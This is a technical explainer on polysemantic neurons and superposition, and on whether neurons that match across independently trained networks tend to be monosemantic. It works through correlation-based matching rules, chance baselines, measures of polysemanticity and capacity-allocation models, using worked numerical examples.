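# Can matching neurons across independently trained networks filter out polysemantic neurons?

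## Polysemantic neurons and how they are recognised

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, and a neuron is one entry in that list after the layer applies its nonlinear function. In a convolutional image network, where each detector slides across the whole picture, "neuron" here means a channel. People who want to know what a network has learned often start by asking what makes each neuron fire, and many neurons fire in response to several unrelated things.

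One proposed way to filter out polysemantic neurons is to train a second network independently and keep only the neurons in the first that have a close counterpart in the second. The next step is to repeat the test, on the surviving neurons or against further networks, in the hope that each round removes more polysemantic neurons. Nobody appears to have published a run of this procedure that scored the surviving neurons after each round, so any answer about whether it works has to draw on studies of a single round, theory and small calculations.

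### One meaning or several

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses a loose one, an interpretable property that most humans would recognise. A monosemantic neuron responds to one coherent feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones.

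*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) shows a polysemantic neuron from the last layer of the image model DINOv2 whose strongest responses include dogs, violins and oceans. Gurnee and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models. In the smallest of them, with 70 million parameters, neuron 111 of layer 1 fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other short phrases with no common theme. By contrast, a neuron in the one-billion-parameter Pythia fires on the keyword "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages have that keyword.

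The phrase neuron is of little use for working out what the network computes, because its firing doesn't show which phrase set it off, and switching it off disturbs all of them. Clean neurons allow much more precise experiments. When Gurnee and colleagues held a single French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model at zero, the model's prediction error rose by 8 percent on average on French text and hardly changed on other text. A common remedy for mixed neurons is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, that rewrites the activations in terms of cleaner units. The matching filter would leave the network's neurons unchanged and set aside the mixed ones.

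### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share. Compound words are a natural case. A language model receives "social security" as two separate tokens, the units into which it splits text, but the pair means something that neither word means alone. There are far too many such pairs for each to have its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security" and also on many other inputs, which differ from neuron to neuron. When the three activations are added together, all three contribute strongly for "social security" but not for most other phrases. The sum separated the compound almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. Sharing is easier because only one two-word phrase can end at any given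 token, so two phrases that share a neuron never occur at the same moment.

Features that share a neuron interfere with each other. Work on toy models suggests a compromise in which the most common and important features get their own neurons and the many rarer ones share. Gurnee and colleagues think, based on the weights of the Pythia models, that the first quarter of the layers relies on superposition much more than the rest.

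Superposition implies that some neurons are polysemantic, because the layer represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose that a layer has 1,000 neurons and represents 5,000 features, each of which activates at least one neuron. The average neuron then responds to at least five features. But the features may be spread unevenly. For example, 900 neurons could respond to one feature each, while the last 100 neurons respond to the other 4,100. Filtering out polysemantic neurons leaves neurons to keep only if the spread is uneven in roughly this way.

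Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Take two features, French text with strength $f$ and Go code with strength $g$, and two neurons with activations $a = 2f + g$ and $b = f + 2g$. Both neurons are polysemantic because each fires for both French and Go. But there are as many neurons as features, and $f$ can be recovered exactly as $(2a - b)/3$ and $g$ as $(2b - a)/3$. The features lie along directions in activation space that differ from the neuron axes, and a change of axes separates them completely. Under superposition no change of axes can do that, because there are fewer axes than features. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives features some tendency to align with neurons, but alignment is not guaranteed.

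A feature that needs several neurons is also weak evidence of superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "athlete", which a network could represent with several monosemantic neurons, one for each type of athlete. This looks much like a feature spread across polysemantic neurons until one checks which neurons fire together.

### Measuring polysemanticity without a second network

Testing whether matching filters out polysemantic neurons requires a measure of polysemanticity that does not itself use matching, because otherwise the filter would succeed by definition. Several such measures exist, but all are proxies.

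The simplest method is to look at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, but this can be badly misleading. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Pythia neuron above responded to many unrelated phrases in a sample of 300 million tokens. In a larger sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those 20 examples would have concluded that the neuron detects a piece of German spelling.

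*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compares two neurons from the same layer of a larger Pythia model. A language model had labelled the top text excerpts of both as JavaScript-related. The researchers ranked functions from a collection of code in six languages by each neuron's average activation and measured how well the top of the ranking recovered the JavaScript, using F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect selection. The neuron with a counterpart in another model scored 0.98, while the one without scored 0.09, compared with 0.06 for a random pick. The second neuron also fired on PHP and other web code, which its top excerpts alone did not reveal, so it may be broad rather than polysemantic.

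A neuron's second meaning is hardest to detect from its top examples when that meaning is rare. For illustration, suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to two features, one of which occurs a hundred times as often as the other. The chance that the top 20 examples contain no instance of the rarer feature is $(100/101)^{20}$, or about 82 percent. With the top 100 examples, it is still 37 percent. If the neuron responds more weakly to the rarer feature, the top examples may never include it, however many one collects.

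Inspection is slow as well, and researchers have tried to automate it by clustering. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, crop the most activating images of a neuron to the relevant region and pass each crop through a model such as CLIP, which turns images into vectors so that similar content gives similar directions. From the $m$ resulting vectors $v_i$ they compute a Clarity score, the average similarity over all pairs:

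$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(v_i, v_j).$$

For the Polysemanticity score they split the vectors into two clusters, $A$ and $B$, add up each cluster and measure how far apart the two sums point:

$$\text{Polysemanticity} = 1 - \cos\Big(\sum_{i \in A} v_i,\ \sum_{i \in B} v_i\Big).$$

The computed scores agree fairly well with human judgements. Dreyer and colleagues report correlations above 0.74 between the two in studies with more than 200 paid online participants.

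The two scores can rank neurons differently. In an invented example with 30 crops, the similarity is 0.8 between crops of the same subject and 0.2 between crops of different subjects. Fifteen dogs and fifteen violins give a Clarity of 0.49 and a Polysemanticity of 0.75. With 29 dogs and one violin, Clarity is 0.76, close to the 0.8 of a pure dog neuron, but Polysemanticity is 0.78 if the clustering puts the violin by itself, slightly higher than for the even split. A rare second meaning in the sample therefore barely lowers Clarity, while a single stray crop can raise Polysemanticity as much as an even split does. Dreyer and colleagues also point out that a neuron for a very abstract concept can have low Clarity because its examples can look unrelated at first glance.

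In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) use a stricter test for polysemanticity. They take the 50 image patches that most activate a neuron, again represented as CLIP vectors, and group them into two to five clusters. Their index is the product of three quantities: how well separated the clusters are, how closely they follow the class labels of the source images, and how clearly a text label fits each one. Each quantity is first calibrated against randomised data so that chance is 0.5, which means a neuron at chance on all three has an index of 0.125. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the index distinguished late-layer neurons from a random baseline almost perfectly. Gupta and Kumar also tested the clusters causally by pasting patches into images. A patch that fitted one of a neuron's clusters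 raised the neuron's activation more than control patches did.

The cluster-separation comparison, one of the three, has a flawed baseline. Gupta and Kumar produce its "random" data by rotating all the vectors together, which preserves every distance. Since the separation score depends only on distances, the randomised data should score the same as the real data, apart from random variation in the clustering algorithm. This factor should therefore stay near chance for any neuron, leaving the index to depend mostly on the other two. The index is also conservative because it multiplies the three factors. A neuron that responds to two unrelated textures gets a low score if neither texture follows a class label or has a good name. This may partly explain why the index rises so steeply with depth in ResNet-50, since later layers respond to things that have names.

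Researchers can also use vision-language models to judge whether a neuron's top images are coherent. Dravid and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each neuron's top 20 images, with maps of where the neuron was active, and asked whether they reflected a single coherent visual feature. Bağcı and colleagues showed three models two grids of nine images each and took a majority vote on which grid was more coherent. This ranks methods but does not assess any single neuron. In one printed example, all three models rejected the same grid, although they gave different descriptions of what seems to be the same picture (a roof, solar thermal tubes and bamboo). The verdict may be more reliable than the descriptions behind it. Both approaches use only the top images, so they can miss other features that activate the neuron less strongly.

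Bağcı and colleagues include a better measure, SIM@1, which uses the full range of a neuron's activations, including weak ones. They pick the single concept that best explains a neuron, have a separate model estimate how strongly that concept is present in each of many held-out images, and correlate those estimates with the neuron's actual activations. The average correlation was only about 0.10 for the ordinary neurons of DINOv2, and 0.34 after the researchers split the neurons into cleaner parts. But a low correlation can also mean that the list of candidate concepts lacked the right one, and a second meaning that occurs in only a handful of images barely changes the correlation.

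The measures that need the least computation ignore the content of the inputs and use the kurtosis of a neuron's activations, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare extreme values. Kurtosis equals 3 for a bell curve, and "excess" kurtosis subtracts that 3. A neuron that activates only when its one feature is present should have high kurtosis, and *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) treats high kurtosis, together with a strong skew towards rare positive values, as expected of a monosemantic neuron.

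The expectation in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* is reasonable, but the converse does not hold, because high kurtosis reflects rare firing, however many meanings a neuron has. For a neuron that is either on, with probability $p$, or off, kurtosis is $1/(p(1-p)) - 3$. A neuron that fires on all French text and nothing else, in a corpus that is one-tenth French, has a kurtosis of about 8. A neuron that fires on ten unrelated phrases, each appearing once per thousand tokens, has a kurtosis of about 98.

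Dravid and colleagues apply kurtosis to a neuron's output instead. They compare its output weights with the direction that represents each token in the vocabulary. A high excess kurtosis means that the neuron acts on a small set of tokens, though those tokens could still belong to unrelated groups. A neuron with a single clear trigger can also have a diffuse effect. For example, Gurnee and colleagues describe neurons that always fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence and raise the probability of most capitalised tokens. Dravid and colleagues advise reading both of their measures as relative trends across populations of neurons. Read that way, the measures can be used to judge whether the neurons that survive a filter are cleaner on average, but not whether any particular neuron is clean.

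All these measures depend on a human judgement of what counts as "unrelated". Gurnee and colleagues examined one neuron that identified the titles of academic papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which most people would accept as the same sort of thing. Their French neuron also fires on French names in non-French text. A neuron they had selected for hockey players looked, on closer inspection, more like a neuron for Canada, and someone who knew little about hockey or Canada might well have called it polysemantic.

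## How neurons in two networks are matched

The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, so neuron 111 in one network has no special relation to neuron 111 in another. Researchers therefore match neurons by how they respond. They run the same inputs through both networks, align the two sets of activations, correlate each neuron in one network with the candidates in the other, and apply a rule to decide which pairs count as matches. Choices at each step affect which neurons pass the filter.

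### Choosing the inputs

The sample of inputs has to be large enough to contain rare features many times. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* used 100 million tokens of text, while *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) used 5 million. In 5 million tokens, two unrelated neurons that each fire once per million tokens will each fire about five times. If they happen to fire on the same token once, their correlation is about 0.2. In 100 million tokens, a single coincidence gives a correlation of only 0.01. Some such coincidences are inevitable because there are billions of pairs to compare.

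In their 2026 study of how matches change with model size, Dravid and colleagues matched neurons between two language models of about 7 billion parameters each, using samples ranging from a thousand to 100 million tokens. The set of matched neurons became more stable as the sample grew, and the researchers chose 10 million tokens as a compromise between stability and compute.

Image generators complicate the choice of inputs because they have activations only for images they produce. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) gets around this by having the generator produce images first and then passing them to the other network. These images may differ from photographs in ways that affect the matches. To test this, the 2026 study matched two image-recognition models on real images and again on generated ones. The generated images gave about 93 percent as many matches, and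 roughly 80 percent of all matches found with either set of images were found with both. This implies that about 86 percent of the matches on real images reappeared on generated ones, so the choice of images changes which neurons match, but not drastically.

### Aligning the activations

Two networks that differ only in their random seed divide each input in the same way, so their activations line up automatically. But language models from different families often split text into different tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* gives this as one reason for comparing only models within a family.

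Dravid and colleagues align text split by different tokenizers using the bytes that encode it. They keep only the token boundaries that both tokenizers share and average each neuron's activations over the tokens between consecutive shared boundaries. For example, if one model splits "unhappiest cat" into "un", "happiest" and " cat", and the other splits it into "unhapp", "iest" and " cat", the only shared boundary inside the text comes before " cat". The aligned positions are therefore "unhappiest" and " cat".

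The averaging loses some detail. If a neuron in the first model has an activation of 0 on "un" and 6 on "happiest", its aligned value is 3. A neuron in the second model with 0 on "unhapp" and 6 on "iest" also gets 3, although it fired on a different piece of the word.

Vision transformers cut images into square patches, and patch sizes differ too. Patches 14 pixels wide divide a 224-pixel-wide image into a 16 × 16 grid, while 16-pixel patches divide it into a 14 × 14 grid. Both Rosetta studies resample the smaller activation map to match the larger by bilinear interpolation, which estimates each new value from the nearest old ones. They then compare activations at every position in every image, so two neurons must fire in the same places to match. If two neurons respond to the same photographs of dogs, but one fires at the ears and the other at the paws, they will correlate only weakly.

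### Computing the correlations

All these studies measure similarity with the Pearson correlation. Let $u_t$ and $v_t$ be the activations of two neurons at aligned position $t$, with means $\mu_u$ and $\mu_v$ and standard deviations $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ over all $N$ positions. Their correlation is

$$r(u,v) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{(u_t - \mu_u)(v_t - \mu_v)}{\sigma_u \, \sigma_v}.$$

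The correlation between two neurons' activations is 1 if one activation is a fixed positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared four image classifiers trained from different starting weights. They chose correlation because it ignores the scale of the activations, which can differ between networks for reasons unrelated to what a neuron detects.

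If two neurons are either on or off, are rarely on, and fire equally often, their correlation is approximately the fraction of firings they share. A correlation of 0.5 means that about half of each neuron's firings have no counterpart in the other, and those firings could reflect a second meaning.

Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated their matching with mutual information, which measures any kind of statistical dependence between two neurons' activations. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same, so correlation seems adequate, at least for these networks.

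Comparing every neuron in one medium-sized GPT-2 model with every neuron in another requires almost 10 billion correlations, because each model has 98,304 neurons. Li and colleagues computed fewer correlations by comparing neurons only within the same layer. That makes sense for networks with identical architectures, but when the architectures differ, a neuron's counterpart may be at another depth, so the Rosetta studies compare neurons across all layers. For the largest language models in the 2026 study, with around 30 billion parameters, one comparison took about 24 hours on eight GPUs.

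### Selecting the matches

The result is a large table of correlations, and different rules can select different pairs from it. Take an invented example with three neurons in each network:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The simplest rule pairs each neuron in network A with its most similar neuron in network B. Li and colleagues call this semi-matching. It pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B2.

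One-to-one assignment, or bipartite matching, uses each neuron at most once and chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation. Here that pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2, for a total of 1.35. A2's better match is taken, so it is paired with a neuron it correlates with at only 0.15. Li and colleagues suggest this could happen if one network used six filters to represent human faces and another used five, since the sixth would have to be paired with something almost unrelated. One-to-one assignment can also separate the two neurons that correlate most strongly. If A1 correlates at 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 correlates at 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2, the highest total comes from pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1.

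Both of these rules find a partner for every neuron in A, however poor the match, so they filter out neurons only when combined with a minimum correlation. Semi-matching with a threshold of 0.5 keeps A1 and A2 and removes A3.

Mutual nearest neighbour matching counts a pair only if each neuron is the other's most similar neuron in the opposite network. A1 and B1 pass. A2 fails because its nearest neighbour is B1, but B1's nearest neighbour is A1. A3 and B2 pass with a correlation of only 0.30 because neither has a stronger match.

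The threshold therefore keeps A2 and rejects A3, while mutual nearest neighbours does the reverse. Both differences matter when filtering out polysemantic neurons. If A1 and A2 are two clean detectors of the same feature, mutual nearest neighbours discards A2 as a duplicate even though it isn't polysemantic. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports that near-duplicates are common among GPT-2's matched neurons. Mutual nearest neighbours also keeps A3, although most of A3's activity has no counterpart in B2.

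Researchers can relax the mutual rule by requiring only that each neuron be among the other's $k$ most similar. With $k = 2$ in the example, A2 and B1 also match. The 2023 Rosetta study used $k = 5$. It also matched the generator's neurons against each other to group duplicates into a single concept instead of losing them. The 2026 study used $k = 1$ and found that larger values gave more matches.

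Matching neurons across more than two networks also requires choosing how to combine the comparisons. Both Rosetta studies pick one network as a hub and keep the neurons in it that have a match in each of the others. These matches do not necessarily resemble each other. If a hub neuron correlates at 0.7 with a neuron in each of two other networks, the correlation between those two neurons can be as low as about zero, because each could share a different half of the hub neuron's behaviour.

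### Comparing with chance

When a neuron has tens of thousands of candidates to choose from, the best correlation will be above zero even if none is related to it. If activations are normally distributed and the sample has 1,000 independent positions, correlations between unrelated neurons vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the highest of 98,304 will typically be about 0.14. With 100 million positions, the highest will typically be below 0.001, although rarely active neurons need more data than this suggests.

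Similarity between neurons can also be misleading because both networks process the same text. Many neurons in each network respond to broad properties, such as how far into the passage a token comes. Almost any combination of neurons in one network may therefore correlate somewhat with a given neuron in the other, and more data won't remove this correlation.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* deals with this by subtracting a baseline. For each layer of the other network, it multiplies the activations by a matrix of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Each artificial neuron that results is a random weighted sum of all the real neurons in that layer. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is its best correlation with a real neuron minus its best correlation with an artificial one, averaged over the set $M$ of other networks:

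$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \Big( \max_{j \in N(m)} r(i,j) \; - \max_{j \in N_R(m)} r(i,j) \Big),$$

where $N(m)$ contains the real neurons of network $m$ and $N_R(m)$ the artificial ones. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.75 and a baseline of 0.15 has an excess of 0.60. One with 0.62 and 0.30 has an excess of 0.32, so it would pass a threshold of 0.5 on raw correlation but fail the same threshold on excess correlation.

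The baseline tests whether the neuron axes differ from random directions in the layer. Random mixing keeps essentially all the information in a layer but removes any advantage of looking at individual neurons. If two networks represented the same features along unrelated axes, real neurons would match no better than random mixtures, and the excess would be close to zero. A clearly positive excess therefore shows that a single neuron in each network represents something similar, which could still be a mixture of features if the mixture is roughly the same in both.

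Because the rule averages over networks, a neuron can pass without having a good counterpart in every network. For example, a neuron with excesses of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 in four networks averages 0.525 and passes a threshold of 0.5. Nandan and colleagues instead apply the threshold to each comparison network separately, which gives a different set of universal neurons for each.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* acknowledges that there is no principled place to put the threshold. The choice greatly affects the percentage of neurons that count as matched. At the latest stage of training that Nandan and colleagues examined, 11.3 percent of neurons passed at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7 percent at 0.5 and 2.4 percent at 0.6.

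Dravid and colleagues used two other baselines for mutual nearest neighbours. First, they matched neurons between untrained networks with random weights. They found few matches, and the number did not rise systematically with network size, so neither the architecture nor the larger pool of candidates explains the matches in trained networks. Second, in trained networks, they shuffled the positions of one network's activations before computing the correlations. Each neuron kept its overall distribution of activations, including how rarely it fired, but the two networks' activations no longer came from the same inputs. The number of matches fell to roughly 20 to 100.

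That number is surprisingly low. In a table of $n \times n$ independent random correlations, each entry has a probability of $1/(2n-1)$ of being the highest in both its row and its column, so the expected number of mutual nearest neighbours is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about $n/2$. Two networks with 40,000 neurons each, close to the smallest language models in the study, would therefore have about 20,000 matches by chance. The actual count is much lower, probably because neurons within a network are correlated with each other, so that many share the same few nearest neighbours. The number of chance matches has to be measured by experiment, because a simple formula can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

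Random mixing tests a case that shuffling and untrained networks don't cover, in which two trained networks represent the same features but with randomly rotated axes. In an idealised layer of 4,096 neurons with equal variance in every direction, a neuron's best correlation with any neuron in the other network would typically be only about 0.06. By the same calculation as before, around half the neurons would still have a mutual nearest neighbour. Real layers might have far fewer, as the shuffled data did. Even so, mutual nearest neighbours would be a safer filter with a minimum correlation or a random-mixing baseline.

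### What a match establishes

A match is evidence that two neurons have similar activations on the inputs in the sample, but they could respond differently to other inputs. For example, one neuron might detect Portuguese and another might detect legislation. If all the Portuguese text in the sample is legislation and all the legislation is in Portuguese, the two neurons could match perfectly, even though a Portuguese novel would activate only the first.

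Similar activations may also come from different computations. A neuron's activation is the result of the earlier computation in its network, and two networks can reach the same result by different steps.

Matched neurons may also have different effects. What activates a neuron depends on its input weights, while its effect on the rest of the network depends on its output weights, which correlation doesn't measure. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes neurons in later layers that raise the probability of a group of tokens, such as years, and others that lower the probability of a similar group. The neurons that lower the probability fire far more often when the next token is in the group. A raising neuron in one network and a lowering neuron in another could therefore have similar activations and opposite effects.

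Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed, then did the same with all the other neurons. Removing the universal neurons had a much larger effect, even though the others make up about 95 percent of the total. This shows only that universal neurons matter as a group. Testing whether two matched neurons have the same effect would require switching off each in its own network and comparing the changes in the two networks' predictions.

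## Why polysemantic neurons should fail to match

The case for the filter starts from the claim that features come from the data. Two language models trained on the same text both benefit from detecting French, so both probably represent it. But the random starting weights partly determine which features share a neuron. One network might combine French with Go code, while another combines French with hockey. So a neuron that responds only to French can have a close counterpart in another network, but the French-and-Go neuron probably won't have one.

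*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* gives two arguments for expecting matched neurons to be more monosemantic, one based on importance and one on probability. The importance argument starts from toy models, which dedicate neurons to their most important features. If larger networks do the same, and networks trained on the same data share those features, then the neurons that recur across networks should mostly be dedicated to a single feature.

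The argument from probability is that if unrelated features are about equally likely to appear on any neuron, two networks are very unlikely to put the same $k$ unrelated features on one neuron, and the chance falls as $k$ grows. For example, suppose each of a layer's 1,000 neurons responds to $k$ features picked at random from 5,000. The chance that a given neuron has an exact counterpart in a second such layer is about 1 in 5 for $k = 1$, 1 in 12,500 for $k = 2$ and 1 in 26 trillion for $k = 5$.

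The filter depends on both arguments. The argument from probability explains why polysemantic neurons shouldn't recur, but in the example four out of five single-feature neurons have no counterpart either, because the second layer dedicates neurons to other features. Single-feature neurons recur reliably only if the networks dedicate neurons to the same features, and the argument from importance gives a reason to expect this.

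The random start can only decide the mixture if many mixtures work about equally well. This is plausible for rare features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) discusses using a single number to represent two features. For example, the number could be $f - g$, where $f$ and $g$ are the features' nonnegative strengths. If only one feature is present, the sign shows which one and the size shows how strong it is. Errors occur only when both are present, so they become negligible as the features become rarer. A network therefore loses little whichever two rare features it combines.

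### Collisions at the start of training

Random initial weights can also produce polysemantic neurons even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte et al. call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* Before training, some neuron happens to respond to a given feature slightly more than the others, and training strengthens that response. If training also favours sparse activations, this neuron tends to become the only one that represents the feature. When the same neuron starts with the strongest response to two unrelated features, it can end up representing both.

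The expected number of such collisions is easy to calculate. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, any two features have a chance of $1/m$ of starting on the same neuron, and there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

With $n = 1,000$ features and $m = 1,000$ neurons, about 500 pairs of features are expected to collide, meaning that they share a neuron. If a second network starts independently, a given pair collides in both networks with probability $1/m^2$. The expected number of pairs that collide in both is $n(n-1)/2m^2$, or about 0.5, so on average one in a thousand of the first network's collisions recurs in the second.

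Some collisions disappear during training. In a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, a collision lasts if the two features push the neuron in opposite directions, which happens about half the time. That leaves roughly $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons, and experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons came close to this number. With 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons, each network would have about 250 lasting collisions, and two networks would have an average of 0.125 in common. The factor of one half may not hold in real networks. The autoencoder's neurons had no nonlinear function, so one feature could use positive activations and the other negative ones, but the usual nonlinear functions remove or shrink negative values.

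A more serious objection is that every training input contained exactly one feature, so features could share a neuron without ever interfering with each other. One critic predicted that if each feature appeared independently and often enough, polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero. The response was that most unrelated features rarely occur together. An experiment that varied how often features co-occur would show who is right. Co-occurrence would also make the mixtures less random. Features that often appear together would be poor candidates for sharing a neuron in any network, so the remaining pairs would be more likely to recur across networks.

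### The correlation between partly similar neurons

Two neurons can match without having all the same features, because a match requires only similar activations. A polysemantic neuron can therefore pass the filter if it correlates strongly enough with a neuron that shares some of its features.

Suppose that two neurons in different networks respond to a common feature $z$, and that each also responds to a private mixture of other things. Scale the activations so that $z$ contributes a variance of 1 to each neuron:

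$$u = z + \epsilon, \qquad v = z + \epsilon'.$$

The isolation score $s$ is the variance that the common feature contributes to a neuron divided by the variance from everything else. If both neurons have the same score, $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ each have variance $1/s$. If the private mixtures are also uncorrelated with $z$ and with each other, the covariance of $u$ and $v$ is just the variance of $z$, which is 1. Each neuron has a total variance of $1 + 1/s$, so

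$$r(u,v) = \frac{1}{1 + 1/s} = \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

This correlation is also the fraction of each neuron's variance that comes from the common feature. An isolation score of 1 gives a correlation of 0.5, a score of 3 gives 0.75, and a score of 9 gives 0.9.

If the fractions differ, the correlation is $\sqrt{q q'}$, where $q$ and $q'$ are the fractions for the two neurons. A mixed neuron therefore correlates more strongly with a pure neuron, for which $q' = 1$, than with another mixed one. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that mixes three features equally. Its correlation with a neuron for just one of them is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. With two equal features it would be about 0.71, and with four it would be 0.5.

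The choice of threshold thus matters a great deal. Return to the example with 1,000 features spread at random over 1,000 neurons in each of two networks, and suppose that every collision lasts and all features contribute equally. In each network, about 368 neurons have exactly one feature, 264 have two or more and the other 368 have none. A filter that requires a minimum correlation with some neuron in the other network would keep approximately these numbers:

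| Minimum correlation | Single-feature neurons kept | Mixed neurons kept |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 368 | 264 |
| 0.6 | 271 | 110 |
| 0.75 | 135 | Fewer than 1 |

At a threshold of 0.6, the mixed neurons that survive each combine two features, one of which has its own neuron in the other network. At 0.75, almost no mixed neurons survive, but the filter also discards 233 of the 368 clean ones because the other network happened to combine their features with others. The example leaves out differences in how important features are, which in real networks might cause the same features to get their own neurons in both.

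A second meaning also has little effect on the correlation if it is rare. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to one feature that occurs once per thousand tokens and another that occurs once per hundred thousand. The common feature contributes about a hundred times as much variance, so $s$ is about 100. Two neurons that share the common feature but have different rare ones would correlate at 0.99. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* suggests that something like this could explain the many near-duplicate neurons within a single GPT-2 model, which may respond alike to common features but each have their own rarer ones. Very few of them have nearly identical weights, which fits this explanation but also fits the alternative that each neuron independently estimates the same feature.

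### Mixtures in toy networks

In toy networks, researchers choose the features, so they can check directly whether networks with different seeds mix them differently. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small autoencoders to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Each feature was present in 10 percent of inputs, independently of the others, and the networks in a pair differed only in their starting weights.

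Longon and colleagues first identified the features that both networks represented well. For each neuron, they then looked for the neuron in the other network with the most similar weights for those features. For almost all neurons, the best correlation was below 0.5. Both networks in the 32-neuron pair represented nearly all 64 features, so the low correlations do not mean that the networks had learned different features. When the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and compared its units instead of the neurons, the similarity rose sharply for the 16- and 32-neuron pairs, and came close to its maximum of 1 for the 32-neuron pair. It fell for the 8-neuron pair, possibly because those two networks shared fewer features.

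These results support the idea that networks can share features but mix them differently, at least when the features are independent. They also show that matching can fail for nearly every neuron. With 64 features in 32 neurons, few neurons are likely to represent a single feature, so a strict filter would have kept almost nothing.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculate how different such networks look by comparing whole layers. They measure whether inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. If both networks contain the same $n$ independent features but mix them at random into $m$ neurons, with $m$ much smaller than $n$, the similarity is about $m/n$. For 1,000 neurons and 5,000 features, the fuller version of the formula gives about 0.17 on a scale where 1 means identical, even though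 the features are the same.

Random mixing is the worst case, so Liu and colleagues also trained pairs of networks from different seeds to compress the same features in a recoverable way. Their raw activations again became less similar as compression increased. In simulations with random mixing, two networks that shared all their features could even look less similar than two less compressed networks that shared only some. An unmatched neuron is therefore poor evidence that the other network lacks its features.

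### How many neurons should match

Dravid and colleagues use the correlation formula in a model of how a network divides its limited capacity among features. The model predicts how the number of matchable neurons grows with network size.

Features have ranks $r = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ in order of importance, which falls as a power law, $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$. If $\beta = 2$, the tenth feature is one hundredth as important as the first. Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$, measured at the neuron where the feature stands out most. The variance from everything else includes a fixed amount of noise, so even a neuron with only one feature has a finite score.

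The benefit of isolating feature $r$ is $w_r \log(1 + s_r)$. The logarithm comes from treating the neuron as a noisy measurement of the feature. If the feature has variance 1 and both it and the noise are normally distributed, the feature's remaining variance after reading the neuron is $1/(1+s_r)$. Raising the score $s_r$ from 0 to 1 halves this variance, but raising it from 9 to 10 only reduces it from 0.10 to about 0.09.

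With $N$ neurons, the scores can add up to at most $\kappa N$, where $\kappa$ is a constant, so a higher score for one leaves less for the others. Dravid and colleagues derive this limit by assuming that the average variance per neuron has a fixed upper bound. Standing out from the noise requires variance, so a limit on total variance also limits total isolation.

The best allocation makes the last unit of isolation equally valuable for every feature that receives any. The derivative of the benefit is $w_r/(1+s_r)$, and setting it equal to a constant gives

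$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0,$$

while features ranked below the cutoff $r_0$ get no isolation at all. They share neurons in superposition. Adding up the scores and setting the total equal to $\kappa N$ determines the cutoff, which grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$.

A feature counts as matchable if its score is at least some threshold $\tau > 1$. At such a threshold, two features can't both qualify on the same neuron, because each would have to supply more than half of its variance. The number of matchable features is therefore also the number of matchable neurons:

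$$r_\tau = r_0 (1+\tau)^{-1/\beta} \propto N^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 2$, $\kappa = 1$ and a threshold just above 1, a network with 10,000 neurons has a cutoff at rank 101 and about 71 matchable neurons, or 0.7 percent. A network with a million neurons has a cutoff at rank 1,001 and about 707 matchable neurons, or 0.07 percent. A hundred times as many neurons therefore give only about ten times as many matchable neurons. The counts of matching neurons that Dravid and colleagues measured in real networks also grow more slowly than network size.

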